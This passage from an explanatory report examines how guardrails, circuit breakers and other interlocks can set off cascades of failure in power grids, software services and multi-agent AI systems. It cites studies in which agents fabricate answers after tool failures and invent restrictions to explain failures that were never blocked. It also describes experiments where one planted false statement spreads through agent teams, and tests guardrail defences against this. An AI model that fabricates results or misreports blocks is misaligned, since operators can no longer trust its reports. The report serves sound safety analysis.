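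Correlation between checks also makes extra ones less useful against real attacks, because an attack that passes one check will probably pass the next. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) argue on theoretical grounds in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* that supervising models may inherit the biases of the agents they monitor and fail together with them. This argument clearly applies to guardrails that share a filter or a supplier, which could also stop many agents at once.

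### What agents do after a block

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, deliberately broke the tools of four agents in 2,100 runs. Each of the 30 tasks had another route to the right answer. The researchers compared the final answers with the correct ones and counted a wrong or unsupported answer, stated as fact, as a fabrication. Some of the faults resembled the action of an interlock:

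| What the agent's tool returned | Correct answer | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |

After a clear denial, agents most often stopped and reported that they could not finish. This is the safest response for whoever receives the result, but it abandons work that could have continued by another route. The denials came from ordinary access controls, not AI guardrails, so the results are only a guide to how agents would respond to a guardrail's block.

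Some agents retry a blocked action. *MENTOR* (2026) describes agents that repeated a blocked call, or tried other calls that were also blocked, until they used up their budget. In one test, a guardrail blocked the agent from booking a business-class seat in 13 of 20 runs and suggested no alternative. In five of the runs, the agent booked no flight. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) found that Llama models tended to enter retry loops when a tool returned an unfamiliar error code, while GPT models did not. Retries also put extra load on whatever the agent is calling.

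An explanation helps agents change a blocked action instead of repeating it. In customer-service tasks, Sankar and colleagues' agents succeeded 72.7% of the time without a guardrail, 68.9% with one that only denied the action, and 70.9% with one that also named the broken rule and offered a hint. The hints reduced repeated calls and raised the number of blocked actions that agents later completed properly from 34 to 48. Both numbers are small compared with the 1,702 calls that the two versions of the guardrail blocked in total, though many of those calls were rightly blocked. Cursor also returns an explanation, and reports that the agent can often continue with a narrower action or a different tool.

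Falling back to another model reassigns work by design, but there is less evidence that agents reassign blocked work on their own initiative. Kaynar and colleagues, Singh, and Sankar and colleagues all tested single agents, with no other agent to take over. This leaves a large gap in the evidence, because reassignment is one of the main ways a tripped agent could move load to its neighbours.

Agents fill the gap with a guess most often when the failure isn't obvious. In Kaynar and colleagues' partial-data runs, a tool returned plausible but incomplete data. One agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up, and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Anyone reading that report would think the task had succeeded. A refusal partway through an answer could have a similar effect if the calling program kept the fragment.

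Empty results are also risky. Singh gave four older models tool results with the success code 200 but empty, broken or incomplete data. In 56.6% of the 396 valid responses, the model treated the result as real, for example by reporting that a customer had no transactions. Singh did not test refusals, but an empty refusal with the same success code could also mislead a poorly written program. If the insurance company's fraud agent refused to examine a claim, the assessment agent might receive an empty list of warnings and conclude that the claim showed no signs of fraud. Explicit errors reduce the danger. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) cites an experiment by Sethi and colleagues in which an explicit error flag eliminated fabrication when a tool failed.

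Singh also found that agents can report a block that never happened. With a neutral prompt, agents invented a restriction to explain a failed tool in only one of 396 responses, and that response cited the limits of the model's own functions, not a policy. After Singh added an instruction to protect privacy and data security, they did so in 15 of 380 responses, citing restrictions such as a privacy rule. An engineer investigating a stalled system might then look for a tripped guardrail when the real cause was a broken database.

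### When stopping one agent stops others

In a recursive shutdown, stopping an orchestrator also stops its sub-agents and any sub-agents they have started. This design makes sense because if the orchestrator has been hijacked, its sub-agents may be carrying out the attacker's instructions, and leaving them running would defeat the purpose of the shutoff. Even if nothing is wrong with the sub-agents, no agent remains to collect their results.

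A shutoff acts regardless of how far each sub-agent has got. Suppose the insurer's triage agent is working unattended and is shut off when it reaches its limit of three denials in a row. If the shutoff is recursive, it may also stop the payment agent after the bank has accepted a payment but before the agent has recorded it. A restarted system could then pay the claim twice. The insurer also cannot stop the supplier's fraud agent, which may keep working on claims that nobody is processing.

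Developers can limit this damage. Sankar and colleagues' guardrail records each approved action before the tool runs, so an agent cannot repeat a single-use operation while the outcome of the first attempt is unknown. If auto mode's classifier finds something suspicious in a sub-agent's history after the sub-agent finishes its work, auto mode passes the results to the orchestrator with a warning instead of discarding them.

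Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* that shared memory and connections between agents make it much harder to return a system to an earlier state. They are discussing corrupted memory, but an interrupted job poses a similar problem, since other agents may already have acted on its unfinished entries.

In a recursive shutdown, sub-agents stop because their orchestrator was shut down, not because their own interlocks tripped, so the shutdown is not in itself a trip cascade. It could start one if agents elsewhere were waiting for the missing results and had interlocks that trip after too long a wait or too many failed requests. This reasoning is based on how such systems work, not on a recorded incident.

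## How cascade models represent one trip leading to others

One trip causes another only if it adds enough stress to a component that is already near its limit. In the example of the three power lines, the load on each line beforehand determined whether one trip led to others. A real grid has thousands of components with different loads, so nobody can work through every case like this. *Initial review of methods for cascading failure analysis* (Baldick, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2008) points out that large blackouts can involve tens or hundreds of events, and that the number of possible sequences grows far too fast for anyone to check them all. For 1,000 components, there are about 10¹⁵ possible sequences of only five failures. Researchers therefore also use simplified models, which estimate how far a cascade is likely to spread without predicting its exact sequence.

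### The CASCADE model

Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2005), in *A loading-dependent model of probabilistic cascading failure*, described a cascade with a handful of numbers. Their CASCADE model has n identical components. Each component starts with a random load, equally likely to fall anywhere between a minimum and a maximum, and trips when its load exceeds a fixed limit. The model runs in stages:

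1. A disturbance adds the same small load to every component.
2. Every component whose load now exceeds the limit trips.
3. Each of those trips adds a fixed load to every other component.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until a stage passes with no new trips.

The arithmetic is easiest if the minimum load is 0 and the maximum load and the limit are both 1. Each trip then adds a load p to every other component.

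"Load" can mean more than electric power. Dobson and colleagues note that many of the ways one failure makes others more likely can be treated as an abstract load, which builds up until it exceeds a component's threshold. A backlog of unanswered requests might be one such load. The model might therefore apply to agent systems, although its designers had blackouts and other infrastructure failures in mind.

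In one of their examples, 1,000 components trip at a load of 1. The initial disturbance adds 0.0004 to every component, and so does each trip. The researchers raised the average starting load by raising the minimum:

| Average starting load | Chance of no trips | Chance that all 1,000 trip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 61% | negligible |
| 0.8 | 37% | 0.3% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 80% |

*A branching process approximation to cascading load-dependent system failure* (2004), an earlier paper by the same researchers, is the source of the 0.3% figure. As the average load rises from 0.8 to 0.9, total failure goes from very unlikely to the most likely outcome. At 0.9, a cascade either dies out early or trips every component.

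### The average number of further trips

The change is abrupt because of how many further trips each trip causes. If 1,000 loads are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each interval of 0.001 contains one component on average. A trip that adds 0.0005 to every load therefore pushes half a component over the limit on average. The general formula is:

λ = np

Here λ is the average number of further trips that each trip causes directly. Dobson and colleagues showed that when n is large and p is small, CASCADE behaves much like a branching process, the same mathematics that describes whether a family line dies out. Each trip has a random number of "children", and the average is λ. If a disturbance causes θ trips at first, those cause θλ more, which cause θλ² more, and so on. When λ is below 1, the expected total is:

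θ + θλ + θλ² + … = θ / (1 − λ)

With 1,000 components, p = 0.0005 gives λ = 0.5, and the expected total number of trips is twice the initial number. Raising p to 0.0009 gives λ = 0.9, and the expected total is ten times the initial number. Outcomes vary widely around these averages. Even at λ = 0.9, about 41% of single trips cause no others, and a few cause a great many.

At the critical point, λ = 1, each trip causes one more on average, and the formula no longer gives a finite answer. Above 1, a cascade may still die out by chance in its first few stages. Otherwise, it grows until no components are left to trip.

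Dobson and colleagues propose designing and operating grids so that λ stays below a chosen limit of less than 1. Engineers usually try to prevent the first few failures, whereas this rule limits how far failures spread afterward. The drawback is that a grid with a lower λ generally has to carry less power.

The formula also implies that many weak links can be as dangerous as a few strong ones. At p = 0.0009, expanding the system from 1,000 components to 1,250 raises λ from 0.9 to 1.125, although no component has become less reliable. This assumes that every trip affects every component. *Probabilistic Load-Dependent Cascading Failure with Limited Component Interactions* (Dobson, Carreras and Newman, 2004) describes a variant of the model in which each trip adds load to only a random sample of the other components, so the size of that sample matters rather than the size of the whole system.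 Most AI agents would fit this variant better, since few agents exchange work with all the others.

### Lowering every trip limit

Stricter protection can also raise λ. The following calculation is an illustration, not a finding about any grid or agent system. Take 1,000 components with loads spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let each trip add 0.0009 to every other component, so that λ = 0.9. Then lower every trip limit from 1 to 0.8. Suppose the operators also reduce the loads until they are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, and that each trip still adds 0.0009. The same number of components now occupies a narrower range, so more of them are just below the limit:

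λ = 1,000 × 0.0009 / 0.8 = 1.125

The average load has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4, yet the system has crossed the critical point. Before the change, a single trip started a cascade that averaged ten trips, including the first. After the change, the branching approximation gives a single trip about a 21% chance of starting a cascade that doesn't die out.

The result depends on the operators reducing the loads when they lower the limits. If they lowered only the limits, about 200 components would trip at once. Those trips would add 0.18 to the load on every remaining component, which would trip about 180 more, and the chain would continue until all 1,000 had tripped.

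The assumption that each trip still adds 0.0009 is more doubtful. Across 1,000 components, this comes to about 0.9, which is more than the 0.8 carried by a component that trips at 0.8. If a tripped component instead passed on a fixed share of its own load, the transfer would shrink along with the limit, and λ would stay at 0.9. For λ to rise as calculated, a trip must create more work than the tripped component was doing, as it did when the insurance company lost its fraud agent and each claim took four minutes of assessment instead of one. Tighter limits are therefore most likely to backfire where the fallback takes more work than the process it replaces.

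CASCADE also leaves out the benefits of protection, such as keeping a component from burning out or stopping a wrong payment. The calculation shows one possible harm from a lower limit, which an engineer would have to weigh against the damage that the lower limit prevents.

### Hidden failures in relays

In CASCADE, a component trips only because of its load, but real relays sometimes trip because of an unnoticed defect. *Anatomy of power system blackouts and preventive strategies*, a report from Virginia Polytechnic Institute, introduced the term "hidden failure" for a defect, unsuitable setting or wrong connection that has no effect until some other event exposes it. *Controlling cascading failures with cooperative autonomous agents* (Hines and Talukdar, 2007) describes a case from 9 November 1965, when a relay with a faulty setting disconnected a line between Niagara and Toronto. The power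 shifted to three parallel lines, which soon became overloaded, and the resulting cascade interrupted service to 30 million customers.

Relays play some part in most major disturbances, but according to Baldick and colleagues, commercial programs for studying grid stability often left them out. Chen, Thorp and Dobson included them in a simulation in *Cascading dynamics and mitigation assessment in power system disturbances* (2005). Each run began with the loss of one randomly chosen line. The program recalculated the power flows and tripped any line above its limit. If there was no overload, every line that shared an end with the last one to trip was exposed to a small chance of tripping by mistake. This chance was normally 1%, but rose steeply if the line was overloaded. A line that survived its first exposure could not trip by mistake later in the run. After every third trip, the program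 adjusted the generators and, if necessary, cut some demand to bring the remaining lines back within their limits.

The researchers ran the simulation on a standard network with 118 nodes and on a 179-node equivalent of the western North American grid. On the smaller network, the expected loss of power began to rise sharply when lines carried an average of 79% of their limits. On the western one, Chen and colleagues tested three remedies:

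- Reducing the rate of hidden failures made large blackouts rarer, but they remained much more common than an exponential distribution would predict.
- Raising the reserve of spare generating capacity from 10% to 20% of demand reduced the risk of the largest blackouts substantially. The researchers warned that growing demand would use up this advantage if the lines stayed the same.
- Correcting overloads after every trip, instead of after every fourth, cut the expected loss of power by almost 60%.

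In this simulation, better relays alone did not remove the risk of a large cascade. However, Chen and colleagues lacked data on how often relays have hidden defects, so they estimated the rate partly by finding the value that reproduced the historical record of blackouts. The match with that record therefore does not independently confirm the model. The simulation also ignored changes in voltage, which contributed substantially to the relay trips of 2003.

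The interlocks in a trip cascade by definition act as set, so a relay with a bad setting can be part of one but a broken relay can't. Bad settings may also be harder to find than broken hardware. According to Barnes, Mate and Tabarez (2021), in *The Risk of Hidden Failures to the United States Electrical Grid*, digital relays can test themselves for some hardware faults but cannot check whether their settings are correct. Maintenance can also leave a relay with bad settings, because a technician may forget to restore the original ones.

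An agent system could contain similar bad settings. The insurer's payment agent halts after twenty incomplete requests, a rule that might do no harm for years until an upstream agent stops filling in the assessment field. Testing the payment agent with complete requests would never reveal the problem.

### The record of blackout sizes

The United States had more than 400 major blackouts between 1984 and 1999, according to Chen and colleagues, and the North American record has a heavy tail, meaning that very large blackouts are rare but far more common than the number of small ones would suggest. If one blackout in ten exceeded 1,000 megawatts and sizes followed an exponential distribution, only one in ten billion would exceed 10,000 megawatts. If sizes instead followed a power law, in which the probability of a given size is proportional to that size raised to the power −1.5, about one in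 32 would. The 2003 blackout disconnected 61,800 megawatts.

Analysts put the exponent for North American blackouts between −1 and −2, a range that includes the −1.5 of a branching process at its critical point. This is consistent with the grid having operated near λ = 1, but doesn't prove that it did. *Scale-free cascading failures* (2024) notes that researchers have proposed many other mechanisms that would also produce a heavy tail.

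The exponent affects how much attention large cascades deserve. Dobson and colleagues calculate that if the cost of a cascade rises in proportion to its size, the contribution to total risk falls only slowly as cascades get larger. If cost rises faster than size to the power 1.5, large cascades contribute more to total risk than small ones, even though they are rarer.

A simulation called OPA offers an explanation of why a grid might stay near the critical point. It has a fast loop, in which lines overload and trip within a single blackout, and a slow loop, which represents years of growth and repair. In the version that *Resilience and performance of the power grid* (2020) describes, demand grows by about 2% a year, with random daily variations, and any line can fail by chance on any day. After a blackout, engineers upgrade the lines that tripped or overloaded. *Effects of demand control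 on the complex dynamics* (2020) describes the same rule and specifies that the repaired lines return to service the next day with more capacity.

In the slow loop, blackouts are rare while the grid has plenty of spare capacity, so nobody upgrades the lines and demand catches up. Once the grid is crowded, blackouts become frequent and lead to upgrades that create spare capacity again. The simulated grid therefore settles close to its limit without anyone intending it.

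*Scale-free cascading failures* finds too little statistical evidence to conclude that real grids behave this way. Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid*, add that nobody has established how the process would work. They suggest that companies may simply be compromising on cost. A company will pay to prevent catastrophes, which become possible when λ exceeds 1, but has less reason to pay for a λ far below 1 and may accept smaller blackouts instead.

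### Whether simple models send load to the right places

The main criticism of simple cascade models is that they send the load to the wrong places after a trip. Many models based on network maps move a failed node's load to its nearest neighbours, but electricity divides among all the available routes according to their impedance. *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack, 2010) gives a small example in which node 2 fails. A neighbour-based model moves its load to nodes 1 and 3. In the electrical calculation, the power instead flows through nodes 5 and 6, and node 3 carries nothing.

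They then removed nodes from 40 areas of the eastern North American grid and compared two measures of the damage. The first was how many generators each remaining node could still reach, based only on the grid's map. The second was the size of the blackout in a simulation that calculated power flows and tripped overloaded lines. The correlation between the two was 0.477 overall, and only 0.21 when the failures were random. Some disturbances that barely affected the connections on the map caused very large blackouts.

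This kind of error could lead engineers to protect the wrong equipment. An earlier study using a network model had concluded that attacks on substations carrying little power could cause disproportionately large failures. But in simulations by Hines and colleagues, removing the ten busiest nodes caused an average blackout of 72%, compared with 5% for the ten least busy. Their benchmark was also a simplified simulation, not a set of real blackouts, so the numbers are better evidence of how much the two methods disagree than of the true risk.

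CASCADE doesn't represent which components are connected. It assumes that every trip adds the same load to every component, which *Scale-free cascading failures* calls too simplistic to capture how power networks behave. Lehmann and Bernasconi (2009), in *Stochastic Load-Redistribution Model for Cascading Failure Propagation*, developed an alternative in which the extra load varies between components and can depend on how much the tripped component was carrying. Dobson, Carreras and Newman themselves described CASCADE as much too simple to represent every aspect of a blackout. They meant it to explain general effects, such as the sharp change near a critical load.

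LaRocca, Johansson and colleagues (2013), in *Topological Performance Measures as Surrogates for Physical Flow Models*, compared nine measures of damage on a 24-node test power grid. Some simple measures gave reasonable estimates of the average damage but could be far off for a particular set of failures. Adding basic facts about supply and demand, without the full physics of power flow, considerably improved the predictions.

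Kornbluth and colleagues defend simple models more strongly. They compared an electrical model with one in which flow takes the shortest path, and both produced similar distributions of cascade sizes. The lines' spare capacity, the network's layout, and the order in which overloaded lines tripped all mattered more than the choice of model. In simulations of the western US grid, the largest blackouts typically took out about 40% of the lines when all overloaded lines tripped together, but only 6% when they tripped one at a time. When lines tripped one at a time, one trip could relieve another overloaded line before it tripped. These findings concern the sizes of cascades, not their locations, so they are compatible with the criticism by Hines and colleagues.

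*Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (Hines, Dobson and Rezaei, 2015) presents a method that avoids guessing where load will go. Successive trips in a blackout can be hundreds of kilometres apart, as they were in the western United States in July 1996, so the paper replaces the map of the grid with a graph built from records of cascades. The graph links two components if the loss of one tends to precede the loss of the other. In a small example with nine lines, the loss of one line led to an average of 3.78 further outages, while the average for every other line was below 1, so a single value of λ for the whole system would have hidden which line most needed attention.

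The method needs to learn from many cascades, which the 2015 study took from a simulator. Real records can at least show how far outages propagate on average. Ren and Dobson estimated this from nine years of records on a grid of about 200 lines, and used the result to predict the distribution of the total number of outages.

### What to measure among agents

Because a stopped agent's work moves only where a rule or another agent sends it, a diagram of which agents exchange messages could mislead as badly as a map of power lines. Before anyone could apply a model like CASCADE to them, they would need to measure four things for each agent:

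- Load, in whatever unit the interlock reads, such as requests per hour, minutes of computing time or money spent. The spread matters as well as the average, because only agents close to their limits are likely to trip next.
- Capacity, meaning how much the agent can handle before its work actually suffers.
- The trip limit, which may be well below capacity. A supplier may not disclose it.
- The transfer per trip, meaning the extra load that each of the other agents receives when this one stops. It includes work that fallback rules redirect and any repeated requests.

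The insurance company shows why the transfer is the hardest to pin down. These are the figures for its assessment agent, in minutes of computing time per hour, when the fraud agent drops out:

| | Ordinary day | Hailstorm |
|---|---|---|
| Load before the trip | 100 | 200 |
| Transfer from the trip | 300 | 600 |
| Load after the trip | 400 | 800 |
| Trip limit | 480 | 480 |

CASCADE treats the transfer as fixed, but here it doubles when the number of claims doubles. If engineers tested the system by switching off the fraud agent on an ordinary day, the assessment agent would cope, so they would have to repeat the test at higher loads to find the danger. With only five agents, they could also calculate each case directly, since the branching approximation is meant for large systems.

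Guardrails and refusals fit the model less easily because they usually respond to the content of a request, not to an amount of work. The branching process can still describe them. Dobson and colleagues note that p can also be the probability that one failure causes another specific failure, without referring to load. An analyst could estimate λ by counting trips. If 200 initial trips across many incidents led to 60 in the next stage, λ for that stage would be 60 / 200 = 0.3.

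The count depends on deciding which trips belong to the same stage. For power lines, Hines and colleagues started a new stage after a gap of at least 30 seconds, and found that 15 or 60 seconds made little difference. Trips among agents may have no such gap, since one agent may time out within seconds of another's trip while a third notices a missing file the next morning. Counting can also make a shared cause look like a cascade. If ten guardrails block the same harmless phrase within a minute, no trip caused another, but a simple count could treat the first as the parent of the other nine.

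The experiments on blocked and broken tools each involved a single agent, so they can't be used to estimate the transfer per trip. A test could estimate it by deliberately stopping agents in a copy of a working system, but stopping them one at a time would not be enough. Hines and colleagues simulated a version of the Polish grid that could withstand the loss of any single component. Of about 4.2 million possible pairs of outages, only 3,170 caused a further outage. Once a cascade had begun, however, each outage was much more likely to cause another.

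## How a stopped component overloads its neighbours in software and agent systems

When a program stops, other programs' rules determine where its work goes. There are four main routes:

- Callers that get no answer retry, which puts more load on the component that is already struggling.
- A load balancer, which spreads requests over identical copies of a service, sends the stopped copy's share to the others.
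- An automatic failover moves the work to a backup, which may have less capacity.
- A rule puts the work in a queue for a person to review.

Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* uses the second route as its example. Copies of an overloaded service can fail one after another, like the three parallel power lines. If ten copies each run at 85% of capacity, losing one raises the load on each of the others to 94%, and losing a second raises it to 106%.

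A queue for human review fills more slowly but also takes longer to clear. Suppose a guardrail at the insurance company holds 8 claims an hour for a reviewer who can handle 10. A storm doubles the held claims to 16 an hour for eight hours, which leaves a backlog of 48. After the storm, the rate returns to 8 an hour and the reviewer can clear only 2 extra claims an hour, so the backlog lasts another 24 working hours. Any agent that limits how long it waits could trip in the meantime.

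### How retries multiply

Suppose an orchestrator asks a sub-agent for a report, the sub-agent calls a search tool, and the search tool queries a database. Each caller tries up to three times before giving up. If the database is down, the search tool queries it three times and reports a failure. The sub-agent calls the search tool twice more, which brings the total to 9 queries. The orchestrator then asks the sub-agent twice more, for a total of 27. IEEE Computer Society's *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems* gives the general formula:

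calls = Xⁿ

X is the maximum number of attempts by each caller, and n is the number of layers above the failure. Three is a realistic value for X, since OpenAI's Python toolkit retries a timed-out call twice by default (Zhang and Wang, 2026, *Cancellation Is Not Enough*).

The full multiplication happens only if every query fails. If failures are independent of one another, the average number of queries for each original request is:

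| Share of database queries that fail | Average queries per original request |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 9.4 |
| 100% | 27 |

Retries therefore add little load when failures are rare, but a lot when the database is least able to handle it. The IEEE Computer Society article attributes the problem to each service handling its own retries in isolation, much as a relay responds only to its own reading.

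An agent can also overload itself. tianpan.co (2026), a software blog, describes an agent that makes dozens of tool calls at once, all drawing on one user's quota. The first few use up the quota and a rate limit blocks the rest. The agent retries, but the retries also count against the limit, so it spends the rest of the session on calls that fail. The blog describes a mechanism, not a particular incident.

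### Overload that outlasts its cause

Retries can keep a service overloaded long after the original problem has gone. Bronson and colleagues introduced the term "metastable failure" for this in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021) and illustrated it with simplified versions of failures at Facebook.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, simulated a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. Callers repeat any unanswered request every four steps. After a small surge, the server works through its queue and recovers. A larger surge makes the queue so long that many requests wait more than four steps, and callers send duplicates. The server has room for only five extra requests per step, so once more duplicates than that arrive, the queue keeps growing even though new requests have returned to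 their normal rate.

In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched public incident reports for such failures. In a talk on the study, Huang (2022) reported 21 of them among more than 600 reports. They were uncommon but serious, most often lasting 4 to 10 hours. Retries sustained more than half of them. Engineers' mistakes, such as a faulty configuration, helped trigger about 45%, and load spikes helped trigger about 35%.

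Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that the underlying fault is a loop in which components disturb one another as each acts to restore its own stability. Their main case comes from an internal incident report at an unnamed gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A manager program kept a minimum number of servers active. Each server sent it regular signals called heartbeats. If a server's heartbeats stopped, the manager treated that server as crashed, put it to sleep and woke a replacement.

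After some servers crashed, the others took on their load and became too busy to send heartbeats on time, so the manager put them to sleep too. Sleep commands took effect faster than wake commands, so the load fell on even fewer servers, and the replacements were overloaded as soon as they started. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones had recovered.

This meets all four conditions for a trip cascade. The manager's rule worked as configured, each trip added load to other servers, and the added load caused more trips. It also involved a misreading like the one in Ohio, because a missing heartbeat looks the same whether a server has crashed or is busy.

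Farahbakhsh and colleagues redesigned the manager to delay each sleep command until the replacements are running. The delay must be longer than the time it takes to wake a server plus the interval between heartbeat checks. If waking takes 60 seconds and the manager checks every 10 seconds, the delay must be longer than 70 seconds. They proved that this design recovers, under the simplifying assumption that servers stop being overloaded as soon as enough of them are active.

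### What a software circuit breaker does

A software circuit breaker counts recent failed calls to a service. Once the count reaches a threshold, the breaker trips, and further calls return an error immediately without reaching the service. A breaker in front of the database in the earlier example would block most of the 27 queries and give the database time to recover.

Brooker (2022) writes in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* that circuit breakers free resources for other work by stopping callers from sending requests that will fail, and that they let a website drop an optional feature while keeping the rest running.

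However, a circuit breaker can enlarge a failure. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives the example of a database that stores customers' records on three machines according to the first letter of their names. A surge of requests from customers called Aaron overloads the machine for A to H. If the breaker treats the whole database as failing and trips, customers such as Jane and Tracy, whose records are on the other machines, lose a service that was working for them. If it doesn't trip, it does nothing to help. Brooker argues that large systems are built to fail partially, whereas "circuit breakers are designed to turn partial failures into complete failures". A better breaker would have to predict whether each call would succeed, but callers usually know too little about the service to do that.

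The effect on other components depends on what the caller does after the circuit breaker trips. Martin Fowler's *Circuit Breaker* suggests queueing a credit card authorisation for later, or showing slightly outdated data. Showing outdated data puts almost no load on other components. Queueing postpones the load until the breaker closes and the stored requests go through. Switching to a second card processor would move the load there immediately, and could trip that processor's own limits.

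### The AWS outage of October 2025

An AWS outage in northern Virginia on 19 and 20 October 2025 included both a metastable failure and a chain of protective actions. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, it began at 23:48 Pacific time with a software bug in DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Two copies of the program that updates DynamoDB's network addresses interfered with each other and left the database's main address record empty. One copy was applying an outdated plan for these addresses. A safeguard should have rejected the plan, but it had run only once, before the plan became outdated. Engineers restored the record by 02:25.

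By then the outage had affected EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines. EC2 tracks each physical server through a lease, which a management system maintains with a check every few minutes. The checks relied on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring for over two hours. When DynamoDB returned, the management system tried to renew them all. There were so many that renewals timed out before they finished. Each timeout added another attempt to the queue, so the system made no progress even though DynamoDB was working again.

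Existing virtual machines kept running, but customers who tried to start new ones got "insufficient capacity" errors, because EC2 does not place new machines on a server without a lease. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 04:14 engineers limited incoming work and began restarting parts of the management system, which cleared the queues. All leases were back by 05:28.

AWS's Network Load Balancer then took protective actions. Its health checks test the load balancer's nodes and the machines behind them, and remove any that fail. That morning the checks ran on newly started machines before their delayed network settings had arrived. Some checks on healthy equipment alternated between failing and passing, so working capacity kept leaving and rejoining the service. These changes overloaded the health-check system and delayed its checks. The delays triggered a second interlock,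 an automatic failover between zones (separate groups of data centres). This failover took more capacity out of service, and applications left with too little had connection errors.

At 09:36 engineers disabled the automatic failover, which returned all the healthy capacity to service and ended these errors. They turned it back on at 14:09, after EC2 had recovered. The common account of the outage is correct that health checks removed working capacity and that engineers had to disable an automatic safeguard to recover. But the safeguard did not start the outage, and disabling it fixed only the load balancer's part of the outage.

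This sequence also meets the conditions for a trip cascade. The stress reached the second interlock through extra work for the health-check system, not through diverted customer traffic. AWS did not report whether diverted traffic then made more nodes fail their checks. Failed health checks also caused AWS to shut down machines used by Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand. Because EC2 still had trouble starting new machines, Lambda ran short of capacity, and engineers had to restrict some of its work. AWS has since announced a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove during a failover.

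In a smaller failure that night, a false trip blocked legitimate customers from the support website. The website had switched to another region as designed, and it could bypass the system that checks customers' accounts if that system failed to respond. But the system returned invalid responses, so the website did not bypass it.

### Retries in front of a language model

Agents depend on servers that run language models, and retries can keep those servers overloaded too. Zhang and Wang tested three open models, one at a time, on a single graphics processor. Their simulated clients sent requests at 60% of the server's capacity, then at 2.7 times its capacity for 107 seconds, then at 60% again for 12 minutes. Each client gave up on a request after 120 seconds and retried it up to three times.

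The surge left about three minutes of unfinished work, so requests at the back of the queue timed out before the server reached them. Clients received no answer to any request first made in the next 12 minutes. They tried each of those requests four times, which raised the load from 0.6 to 2.4 times capacity. Without retries, all three models recovered within the 12 minutes. After a smaller surge, at 1.5 times capacity, they recovered even with retries, because the backlog was shorter than the clients' time limit.

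Having the server cancel requests when clients gave up did not restore service in any run with retries, although it kept the server from finishing answers nobody would receive. The likely reason, based on records from one model, is that a typical retry reached the front of the queue less than half a second before its own time limit expired. The server started work on it, then discarded that work when the client gave up. Such requests accounted for 79% to 85% of the prompt text the server processed.

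Two other measures did restore service on all three models. One limited retries to 10% of first attempts, but in tests on one model it delivered answers to only about half of the requests made during the surge. The other connected each retry to the work already under way for the same request, and eventually delivered every answer. But service did not recover when Zhang and Wang combined this measure with immediate cancellation, which left no work for the retries to join.

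A time limit is an interlock because it stops a request once the wait passes a set length. The chain of timeouts in this experiment therefore fits the definition of a trip cascade, though it involved simulated clients rather than agents. The clients sent new requests on schedule without waiting for earlier answers. An agent usually waits for an answer before taking its next step, so stalled agents might send fewer new requests and give the server more time to recover.

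### How errors spread between agents

The most direct measurements of cascades between agents concern errors, not load. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) set up small teams of agents with six popular frameworks. They planted one false statement, an outdated notice about a change of data source, in the instructions of each team's first agent, and counted how many agents repeated or relied on it. In five frameworks every agent eventually did, including those assigned to review the others' work. In the sixth, an average of 89% did.

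How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In two frameworks where a central agent directs the others, an error planted in the central agent reached the whole team, while one planted in a worker reached only 10% of the team in one framework and 16% in the other.

Xie and colleagues propose a condition for when an error will grow:

βρ(A) > δ

Here β is the chance that an agent picks up the error from another agent in one round, δ is the rate at which agents drop it, and ρ(A) measures how connected the agents are. The condition plays a similar role to λ > 1 in the grid cascade models. For five agents that all read one another's messages, ρ(A) is 4. In a test of this arrangement with a harmless codeword, the fitted values were β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, so βρ(A) was 1.48, far above δ.

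The condition works less well for a one-way chain, in which each agent reads only the previous agent's message. In such a chain, ρ(A) is 0, so the condition predicts no growth, yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents. The condition can miss errors that travel down a line without returning to an earlier agent. Xie and colleagues describe their risk measure as a theoretical heuristic, not a calibrated prediction.

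They also tested defences, on three of the frameworks, with false statements inserted through messages:

| Defence | Final result free of the error | Final result free of the error and usable |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own work | 32% | 32% |
| AGrail, a guardrail that checks whole messages | 79% | 11% |
| A guard that restricts which agent may act next | 76% | 16% |
| Xie and colleagues' system, balanced setting | 93% | 91% |

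The second and third defences often stopped the error by halting the work. Xie and colleagues' system did better by breaking messages into single claims, blocking those that contradicted confirmed facts, and sending them back for correction. It used about 31,000 tokens (small units of text) for each usable result, compared with about 20,000 for AGrail.

These results show that guardrails between agents can leave a whole team without a usable result, but not whether one block led to another, because the researchers did not limit the agents' capacity or measure how a block changed the load on other agents. Every defence test also included a planted error, so the results don't show how often guardrails trip falsely in ordinary work.

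### Whether a trip cascade among agents has been documented

None of these incidents and experiments is a documented trip cascade among AI agents. The gaming platform and AWS cases involved conventional software, and Zhang and Wang's measurements of overload did not involve agents either. Xie and colleagues did study agents, but they did not measure overload. The evidence supports each part of the mechanism separately, but it is still an inference that the whole chain can occur among agents.

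The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that such cascades don't happen. Few organisations had connected many agents by mid-2026, and a company investigating a stalled system might not record which safeguard acted first.

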